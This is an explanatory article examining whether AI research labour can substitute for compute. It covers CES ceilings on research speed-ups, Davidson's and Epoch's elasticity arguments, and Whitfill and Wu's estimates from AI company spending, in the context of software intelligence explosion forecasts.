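# Can AI labour substitute for compute in AI research?

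## What do labour and compute each do in AI research?

AI research is the search for better ways to build AI systems, such as new model designs, better training methods, better data and faster code. Its two main inputs are research labour and computing power (compute). Labour is the thinking, coding and judgement that go into the work, whether people or AI systems supply them. Compute is the chips, mostly in large data centres, on which researchers train and run models. For most of the field's history people supplied all the labour. AI systems now supply a growing part of it, and companies may soon be able to add AI labour much faster than they can build data centres. Plentiful AI labour might then make up for scarce compute, or research might stall because there are too few chips to test ideas on.

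### From an idea to a training run

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers to describe their work, and they described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running experiments, studying the results and starting again. Sparse attention, an idea that came up in those interviews, can illustrate the loop. A language model processes text with a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the other words in the passage. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples them. Sparse attention clearly saves compute by skipping most of these comparisons, but it is much less clear whether the model still works well without them, and there are many possible rules for choosing which ones to skip.

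Suppose a researcher at a large AI company thinks of a new rule. At first, working on the idea takes almost only labour. She reads earlier work, thinks about why the rule should help, and decides whether to pursue it before other ideas. Owen's interviewees considered this stage vital, though it seemed to take little of a project's time.

Then she has to write the code, which is slower. One interviewee had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Another said that the hardest bugs are the ones where nothing crashes and the numbers are simply wrong. These interviews are from 2024, and AI systems have since taken over much of the coding: Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits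 in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. (A share of code is not a share of the research, of course.)

Next, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in their attention rule and compares them. This takes little compute. The research organisation Forethought interviewed five current and former researchers from leading AI companies in March 2024. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that coding time is usually what limits experiments of this size.

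If the rule looks good, she trains pairs of larger models at several sizes to see whether the gain holds up, shrinks or disappears. There is little new code to write and the small runs have already exposed most of the bugs, so this stage mainly takes chips and time. One of the researchers in Forethought's interviews said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Labour is still needed to judge whether a gain is real or noise, whether to stop a run early, and whether the next size up is worth running. Those judgements determine how much compute the idea uses.

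Finally, the company may adopt the rule, along with many other changes, in the training run for its next major model. Such a run can occupy a large cluster of chips for three months or more, and it needs people or AI systems to look after it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, is an attempt to list the tasks in a frontier company's research. Its more than sixty entries include watching runs for faults, restoring them after failures, and keeping the cluster in use.

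The inputs to a research project shift from nearly all labour at the proposal to a very large amount of compute at the end, so a sudden surplus of labour would probably help most near the beginning. Forethought summarises the interviews similarly, saying that the gains would likely be larger for small experiments than for large ones.

### Three uses for the same chips

The sparse-attention project used two kinds of compute. Researchers use experimental compute to test ideas, and it covers both the small pairs of models and the large ones. Training compute goes into the final training run of a model that the company releases. A third kind, inference compute, runs models after training, such as when a chatbot answers a customer's question.

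AI systems that do research also need inference compute. If one writes the code for the new attention rule, it occupies chips that could be running experiments. Unlike human labour, AI labour can therefore be increased by taking chips away from experiments. Some reallocation is already under way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting share in that statement, so the new share could still be small.

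The word "compute" causes confusion in this literature because papers use it for different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it only for inference compute and warns that the model does not describe what happens when experimental compute runs short. Whitfill and Wu (2025) address that shortage in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A finding about how many AI researchers a data centre can host therefore does not show whether they will have enough compute for their experiments.

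AI systems doing research could be very numerous, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could have the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. Their figure assumes AI systems with expert-level research ability that cost about as much to run as today's systems, but they might cost much more at first. In one case Forethought considers, an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do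 the work of only a few thousand people.

### What research produces

A successful rule for sparse attention would let the company reach the same performance with less compute. Economists who model AI research usually measure its output as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods had cut the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10-fold a year, for all methods together.

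The measure tracks how much compute researchers need to repeat an old achievement. It misses new capabilities that no earlier model could have matched with any amount of compute, and these make up a good deal of progress.

Efficiency gains also feed back into the inputs to research. When a model of a given size and quality takes less compute to train, the same chips allow more experiments at that level. When it takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers. The compute needed for training and for running need not fall at the same rate, although Forethought roughly guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months for both.

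### More, faster or better researchers

A company can increase its AI labour in three ways. It can add parallel labour by running more copies of an AI researcher at once, all with the same speed and ability. It can raise serial speed by making each copy work faster. Or it can raise capability by using an AI system that is better at the work, including choosing what to try.

Ten copies could each code a different sparse-attention rule on the same day. A single copy working ten times as fast could also code ten rules in a day, and if the tests finished in time, it could look at the result of the first before designing the second. A more capable researcher might see from the start that seven of the ten rules could not work, and never test them.

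Companies can use efficiency gains to run more copies of an AI system or to run each copy faster. Forethought's interviews combined the two in a scenario where each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Forethought counts this as a 900-fold increase in labour. Multiplying the two numbers treats one faster researcher as equivalent to several slower ones, a convenient assumption that may be wrong.

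### Complements and substitutes

A bakery needs bakers and ovens. If it has only one oven, a second baker helps by having dough ready whenever the oven is free, but a tenth adds almost nothing. Economists call such inputs complements. Bakers and mixing machines are closer to substitutes, because a bakery with too few machines can have more people knead by hand.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. If mixing machines become one percent cheaper relative to bakers' wages and the bakery moves to two percent more machines per baker, σ for bakers and machines is 2. If ovens become one percent cheaper relative to wages and the bakery moves to only 0.2 percent more ovens per baker, σ for bakers and ovens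 is 0.2.

Inputs with σ below 1 are gross complements, so if one stays fixed while the other grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling. Inputs with σ above 1 are gross substitutes, and either can take over from the other, so output has no ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, there is also no ceiling, but each doubling of the growing input raises output by the same percentage, which is less than 100%. Many papers use the CES production function, in which σ is constant. Some of them write ρ (rho) instead, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means gross complements.

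If labour and compute are complements but σ is only a little below 1, the ceiling may be so high that extra labour keeps helping for a long time. For AI research, it therefore matters both whether σ is below 1 and, if so, how far below.

### The software intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates three feedback loops that might drive one. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with the help of robots, produce more chips. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by the software loop alone, with compute fixed.

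To be "self-sustaining", the acceleration has to continue, with each doubling of efficiency arriving sooner than the one before. If AI labour made research five times faster and the pace then gradually fell, that would be important but not an explosion in this sense. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, even fully automated research could slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find or some other input ran short.

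The definition holds compute fixed because the software feedback loop runs much faster than the hardware one. An improved AI system can return to research almost at once, whereas new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction, so the stock of chips is roughly constant over a few months. This is a simplification, because companies would keep installing chips they had already ordered, and Forethought notes that hardware growth would make an intelligence explosion more likely. Still, holding compute fixed isolates what software research could do without additional hardware.

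People who expect compute to limit progress point out that machine learning is empirical. Researchers cannot tell whether a new attention rule will hold up in a large model without training one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rejects the strong form of this argument but states it clearly. On this view, extra researchers help a company use its chips better only up to a point, after which having more people to code experiments makes no difference. Progress would then slow because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more experiments. More efficient algorithms would not solve this if the tests that matter have to grow along with the largest models. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They guessed that 900 times as much labour would make progress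 perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, even with compute still growing at its usual rate.

The opposing view is that better researchers could get more information from experiments with the same compute. They could find a design flaw before a run starts, stop the run once the answer is clear, and choose small tests that predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu give better selection and design of experiments as the main reason why labour and compute might be gross substitutes. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a trained model, hardly need large experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If so, choosing experiments well could matter more than running many. People who hold this view can accept that compute would eventually limit progress. Forethought thinks it could well do so, but sees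 a good chance that this would happen only late in a software intelligence explosion.

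## If labour and compute are complements, how much can extra labour speed up research?

The CES function shows how high the ceiling on research speed is when labour and compute are complements and only labour grows. Applied to AI research, the function is

speed = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and speed is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The compute weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. ρ is negative when labour and compute are complements. K, L and speed are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1.

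If K stays at 1, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, L^ρ shrinks as L grows because ρ is negative. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.40, so the bracket falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. Raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives a speed of 2.4. A hundred times the labour gives 3.9. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, only γ remains in the bracket, and the speed approaches γ^(1/ρ), which here is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times today's speed.

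Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, calculated such ceilings for several values of ρ, with γ fixed at 0.5. The table lists them, along with the speeds the formula gives as labour increases towards each ceiling.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4.0× | 4× |
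| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9× | 6.8× | 34× | 102× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 316× | none |

The first tenfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of two or three in almost every row. The rows differ more at larger increases, and at a hundred-thousandfold increase a small change in ρ makes a large difference. A company that measured the effect of a tenfold increase would therefore learn little about the maximum speed-up it could get from extra labour.

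The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, which gets less attention. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 times today's speed if γ is 0.3, but 2.4 times if γ is 0.7. At the starting point, γ is the percentage by which research speeds up when compute rises by one percent. By choosing 0.5, Davidson therefore assumes that a one percent increase in either compute or labour would speed up research equally today.

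### A number borrowed from manufacturing

The best-known argument for a low limit on this speed-up comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch had earlier estimated that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but it now thinks effort is most likely not the only input. It notes that AI has had faster growth in experimental compute and faster progress than other kinds of software, with each growing around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but grants that it can't show whether experiments and effort are complements.

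Epoch needed a value of σ for AI research to work out how soon a shortage of compute would slow research, but it knew of no good estimate. It instead used 0.7, roughly the elasticity between capital and labour that Oberfield and Raval (2014) found for US manufacturing in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. According to Epoch, that value is already low enough for a software-only explosion to "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

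A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of −0.43 and, with γ at 0.5, limits research speed to about 5 times today's. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6.) Epoch's claim, though, was about the total gain in efficiency, and Davidson was not sure how Epoch had reached it. One possible explanation is that extra labour becomes less effective well before research speed reaches its ceiling. In the formula, one percent more labour raises speed by 0.5 percent today, but by only about 0.27 percent once labour has grown tenfold. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, the acceleration could end around that point, with research still faster than it is now.

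Epoch's second piece of evidence was that software libraries, AI coding tools and labour-saving laboratory equipment have already automated much research work without dramatically speeding up science. But it called all this evidence low in quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research. It concluded that a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

The manufacturing estimate comes from careful work on a very different question. Oberfield and Raval used US census data on manufacturing plants, more than 180,000 in each census, to compare plants in areas with high and low wages. Plants have a reason to use more machinery per worker where labour costs more, and Oberfield and Raval estimated σ from the size of that response. For single plants, σ was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The sector as a whole is more flexible, because when wages rise, plants that rely on machinery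 also take business from plants that rely on workers. In the published paper (Oberfield and Raval 2021), σ for the whole sector is 0.5 to 0.7, slightly lower than in the working paper that Epoch cited. With γ at 0.5, a σ of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 2.

Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution even between capital and labour in ordinary production. Oberfield and Raval list earlier estimates from 0.5 to 1.6, and the higher ones would mean no ceiling on the gains from extra labour. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and traced most of the disagreement to how each study modelled technological change. The high values may deserve less trust. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, examine how far choices of method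 and publication bias (the tendency of some results to get published more readily than others) explain the large elasticities in the literature.

### Does the number carry over to AI research?

Davidson thinks that such estimates reveal little about AI research, and that the true ρ is probably closer to zero. He points out that many of them measure how output responds within a year or so of a change in the inputs, and that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. His explanation draws on Jones (2003), *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. In standard growth theory, σ must be exactly 1 to reconcile steady growth with the rapid fall in computer prices, yet capital's share of income varies more than it would if σ were 1. In Davidson's account, Jones answers that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers cannot use them well at first, because its methods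 suit the old mix of workers and machines. Over time it finds methods that suit the new mix, and σ rises towards 1.

Human researchers might take years or decades to reorganise their work, but Davidson suggests that very fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks, so σ would be close to 1 almost from the start.

This reply has less force against the estimate Epoch used. Regional wage gaps in the United States last for decades, so Oberfield and Raval treat their plant-level figures as long-run responses. When they follow the same plants over time, they do find the pattern Davidson describes, with a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, but both are low. In their model, if a lasting change in wages also leads inventors to develop different machines, the resulting σ lies between the original estimate and 1. The economics therefore gives a reason to expect a σ above 0.7,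 but does not show that it reaches 1.

Davidson also repeats a toy argument that labour can replace compute completely. An unlimited number of AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, so they would need no experiments. He does not think this could happen in practice. The argument also fails in principle if the researchers run on chips, because doing that arithmetic by thought would take far more compute than running the training.

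His point about extrapolation is harder to answer. The studies behind these estimates typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists like the CES function partly because it is easy to work with, and nobody has tested it over anything like that range. The argument for a ceiling depends on the function's assumption that σ stays the same however lopsided the inputs become. But σ could also fall as labour becomes more abundant, which would make the ceiling lower than the formula gives, so this is a reason for uncertainty more than for optimism. The manufacturing data also cover only the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

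Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up between about 2 and 100. A ceiling of 2 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of AI progress. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts those below 30, based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as speeding up every layer of the software and running experiments more cleverly. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He adds that the low-ceiling view fails if even one route to faster research avoids heavy use of compute.

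Davidson acknowledges that this is a judgement and that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Forethought's interviews do not settle the question. Interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would speed up research 2- to 20-fold. With γ at 0.5, the formula gives a ρ of about −1 for a speed-up of 2 and about −0.07 for a speed-up of 20, a range that covers nearly every position in the dispute. The interviewees also assumed growing compute and faster researchers, which this range does not account for.

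Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. This somewhat understates the difference. By the formula, a thousand times the labour speeds research up 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, which is already a threefold gap. But both are large accelerations, so he is still right that scarce compute would not prevent the early stages of an explosion if ρ is in this range.

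He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. That requires about 17 doublings of efficiency. Forethought guessed that efficiency was doubling every six months in early 2025, so research would have to run more than eight times as fast for the whole year. Whether this is possible depends largely on whether ρ is −0.4 or −0.2, because the first value caps the speed-up at 5.7 times and the second at 32 times.

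The sceptics' forecasts are not very far from Davidson's. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, repeats the bottleneck argument and adds that many important algorithmic advances seem to work only at large scale. However, he describes his arguments as "not very strong" and gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Davidson's forecast is for a different event, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

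### Bob, the abacus and the growth of compute since 2012

In the online discussion of Davidson's note, a critic raised a different objection, that the formula can understate how much extra labour speeds up research. The critic imagined a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist in Bob's world could set γ to 0.5 and ρ to −0.4, and conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about six times faster than Bob. But the real world, with ordinary human researchers, is obviously far more than six times faster than Bob.

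In the critic's second case, the reverse of the first, an AI company has its present staff but its only compute is one man with an abacus. The two inputs play the same role in the CES function, so the same numbers would imply that replacing him with a modern data centre could speed up the company's research only about sixfold.

Davidson answered that γ = 0.5 is an assumption about the starting point, and that it fits our world but neither of these two examples. AI companies today pay a great deal for the best researchers, and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input alone is holding them back. In the examples, Bob could not use the chips he already has, and nobody would pay for more of them, while the staff with the abacus would gain almost nothing from another colleague.

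Arithmetic supports him. Suppose γ is 0.5 today, ρ is −0.4, and today's workforce amounts to 10,000 Bobs. With only one Bob, compute has very little influence, and one percent more of it raises his speed by only about 0.02 percent. The ceiling on what extra labour could do is then more than 10,000 times Bob's speed, so the formula, applied consistently, gives no absurd answer for him. The case does show that ρ alone doesn't determine the ceiling, which also depends on how much each input matters today.

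The critic had a stronger argument from history. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million. Labour at the frontier had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Both figures are rough guesses. If the two inputs are strong complements, growth this uneven should mean that one of them was nearly useless either in 2012 or now. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were in balance just as AI labour was about to take off.

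If labour and compute are in balance today (γ = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that unlimited extra researchers would have sped up progress by only 3 to 6 percent. That is hard to believe of a field with a thousandth of today's labour or less. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 instead, still with ρ = −0.4, labour would now be so scarce that adding more could speed up research by a factor of at least 10,000, and extra chips would be close to worthless. With the balance placed today, unlimited labour in 2012 would have made progress about 1.6 to 2.1 times faster at ρ = −0.2, which still seems low, and 16 to 29 times faster at ρ = −0.1.

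Davidson found this argument fairly compelling against the simple version of the formula, and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. A lower value could still fit the history if better tools have let each researcher use far more compute, because effective labour would then have grown faster than the number of people. The scarce input may also be something other than raw compute. Davidson suggested near-frontier experiments, meaning tests that use, say, one percent as much compute as the largest training run. Because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, he guessed that the number of such tests a company can run had stayed level or fallen a little over the past decade. If that number is the second input, the lopsided growth largely disappears, and history is no longer evidence against a ρ of −0.4.

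The critic proposed another solution, which treats labour and compute differently. More compute might always speed up research, while more labour helps only up to some limit, perhaps because eventually nobody can design the experiments any better. Extra labour could then have little room to speed up research today without implying that extra compute was useless in the past. But if a company kept increasing both inputs in step, adding labour would eventually stop helping at all. The critic found this implication a bit wild, and Davidson did not.

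So the history makes a ceiling of 5 or 6 hard to defend if raw compute is the scarce input and σ is constant, but it is much weaker evidence against a low ceiling caused by a shortage of large experiments. The manufacturing estimate can't distinguish between these two cases, because it contains no information about experiments.

The critic also argued from the formula that when two inputs are gross complements and one gets cheaper, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budget on it. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but the critic thought it very false that AI companies were spending a shrinking share on compute. Another participant replied that growth in quantities proves little by itself, since companies would buy more compute per researcher as its price fell even if σ were well below 1. Estimating σ requires knowing how much the ratio of compute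 to labour moved for a given change in their relative price, which Whitfill and Wu set out to measure with data from four AI companies.

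## What does the spending of AI companies show?

Whitfill and Wu start from the assumption that an AI company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. It pays a wage w for each researcher and a price r for each unit of experimental compute, and it picks the number of researchers (H) and the amount of compute (K) that reach a given research speed at the lowest cost. At the cheapest mix, one more dollar speeds up research equally whether it goes to staff or to chips, because otherwise the company could save money by shifting its budget. With the CES function, that condition becomes

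ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a graph of ln(K/H) against ln(w/r).

When chips get cheaper, a company with σ equal to 1 still spends the same share of its budget on chips and on staff. The share spent on chips grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

### Four companies over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Only DeepMind's cover the whole period from 2014 to 2024. Anthropic enters in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023, and the regressions use 27 firm-years in total. (The years that the paper lists add up to 25, so either the list or the count is slightly off.)

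The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include all employees, not just researchers. The best sources for wages are the financial statements of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with data from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They took the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They also assumed that AI systems did none of the research labour before 2025.

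Experimental compute was the hardest to find, because companies rarely say how much they use. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train each company's released models, for every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable.

These data give an estimate of 2.58 for σ. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a company will use about 380 times as much compute per employee when chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages.

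Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If K_train is the compute in the company's training runs, the number of such experiments is xK/K_train. The factor x allows for tests smaller than the full run: if a test one thousandth the size of the final run is informative enough, x is 1,000. Each near-frontier experiment then costs rK_train/x. Chips got cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so much faster that the price of an experiment rose more than wages did. The equation gains a term for training compute:

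ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_train

This time the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

AI companies' spending supports opposite answers depending on what we assume they were buying. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of their research budgets. The price of raw compute fell, so if companies were buying that, the growing share suggests that labour and compute are substitutes. The price of near-frontier experiments rose, so if companies were buying those, the growing share suggests that labour can't easily replace compute. In Whitfill and Wu's growth model, a software intelligence explosion is plausible in the first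 case and fairly implausible in the second.

### How precise are the estimates?

The paper repeats both regressions on smaller samples and with other methods. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
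| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The standard errors include Whitfill and Wu's guesses about how wrong each data source might be, except in the row on local wages. The main near-frontier estimate is compatible with any σ from zero to about 0.7, using the usual range of two standard errors either way. The top of that range is the manufacturing value that Epoch borrowed, which allows a roughly fivefold speed-up when γ is 0.5, so "strong complements" could describe quite different futures.

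The raw-compute estimate looks safely above 1 in the full sample, but not from 2020 onwards, the period most like the present. A commenter on the paper's online version noticed that compute per employee had not risen much since 2018.

The 27 firm-years also contain less information than 27 independent observations would. Companies rent similar chips at similar prices in any given year, and the regressions control for lasting differences between companies but not for differences between years. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few trends that ran at the same time for a decade, as chips got cheaper, training runs got bigger and companies hired more people. Any other trend from the same years could have produced the slope. For instance, researchers may have become more productive, which would raise both their pay and the amount of compute each could use.

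Whitfill and Wu tried to deal with that problem by using only the part of the price ratio that local wages for skilled workers could predict. The result, shown in the table's row on local wages, changes little. But local wages also tend to rise over time, so the method probably picks up much the same trend.

### The one-third rule

The one-to-three ratio comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied it to a different quantity, since their training figures cover only released models. The final training runs for those models seem to have cost a small part of the $3 billion.

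Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training that year, and another $1.8 billion on inference. The reported $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years, and Epoch guessed that the full amount was twice as large. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the cost of the final runs behind OpenAI's released models at about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the total. They found shares of 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Cheryl Wu also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

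For every dollar these companies spent on final runs, they spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research compute, whereas the one-third rule allows 33 cents. The gap is probably somewhat smaller when measured in calculations rather than dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Another commenter worked out that the paper's method gives OpenAI about $30 million worth of research compute in 2024, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied, correctly, that an error in the ratio only shifts the line up or down, without changing its slope, if the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year. The slope would change if the true ratio drifted as chips became cheaper, and there are signs that the ratio can move quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion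 in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet the company trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

For the near-frontier version, the rule causes a worse problem, which a footnote in the paper partly concedes. If K is always one third of K_train, the number of near-frontier experiments is x/3 for every company in every year. The data contain no variation at all in one of the two inputs. Replacing K with K_train/3 in the equation and cancelling K_train leaves

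ln H = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln K_train

Experimental compute has dropped out of the regression, which now measures only how headcount moved with relative prices among years with equally large training runs. The estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was about 0.1 percent higher when compute was one percent cheaper relative to wages. It is hard to see how this could show what researchers do when they can't run enough experiments. If the true number of experiments had grown by 0.5 percent for each one percent fall in the relative price of compute, with training runs held at the same size, the estimate would have been 0.40 rather than −0.10.

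According to the model, the coefficient on training compute should also equal σ. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the price term alone, and their tables don't report the coefficient on training compute, but growth rates give a rough idea of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024, and training compute growth of four- to fivefold a year across the field. If headcount rises with training compute to the power σ, these rates imply a σ between about 0.4 and 0.8, or higher after allowing for cheaper chips. This estimate is no better than the one from the price term, because much of the hiring may have been for sales and products. Still, it comes from the same equation under the same one-third rule, and it is well above zero.

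The rule also undermines the paper's main argument for choosing between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. Adding it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. In the online version of the paper, they said they would therefore choose near-frontier experiments if they had to, though they called the logic far from airtight. But when experimental compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, holding one constant also holds the other constant, so the estimate would almost certainly have fallen sharply whichever version was true.

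### Do companies spend where research gains most?

Both regressions rely on the assumption that companies divide their spending to minimise costs, and one commenter doubted that they do. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. On those guesses, one percent more labour raises output about 2.5 times as much as one percent more compute. A cost-minimising company with σ equal to 1 should then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of that ratio.

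Whitfill and Wu answered that the best figures they had, for OpenAI in 2024, were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That ratio of 0.7 reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.6. If OpenAI instead spent about $4.5 billion on compute other than final training runs, as Epoch AI's later and broader estimate suggests, the ratio is 0.16 and the gap widens to a factor of 16. Epoch AI also has figures for the two Chinese companies for parts of 2025. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million. Their ratios are between 0.3 and 0.4, even if every employee is counted as a researcher.

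Either the commenter undervalued chips or these companies are not minimising costs at the prices in the data. The second could be true for several reasons. Some compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and may not cost the market price. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, which have become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017, while the paper assumes that salary is always 40 percent of total pay. A company that is already growing fast may be unable to train and manage more new people at any wage. Companies may also buy chips to serve customers, or to prepare for when AI systems can do the research.

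Whitfill and Wu agreed that difficulties in hiring as companies grow and bulk discounts on chips would bias their estimate of σ. The direction of the bias depends on the cause. If the true cost of adding a researcher has risen faster than the wages in the data, the regression understates the change in the relative price of labour, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high. The estimate is also too high if companies enlarged their training runs because customers would pay for better models, since the one-third rule counts any increase in training compute as an increase in experimental compute.

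The commenter's point also affects the ceilings on research speed, because if companies minimise costs, compute's share of research spending equals its weight γ today. The commenter's guesses put γ at about 0.29, and at ρ = −0.4 unlimited labour could then speed up research at most 23-fold. At the same ρ, OpenAI's ratio of 0.7 gives a γ of 0.59 and a ceiling of 3.8-fold, and the ratio of 0.16 gives a γ of 0.87 and a ceiling of 1.4-fold. Davidson's choice of γ = 0.5 gave a ceiling of 5.7-fold. People who agree on σ could therefore still disagree widely about the ceiling, depending on whether they trust company budgets or a researcher's sense of what would help.

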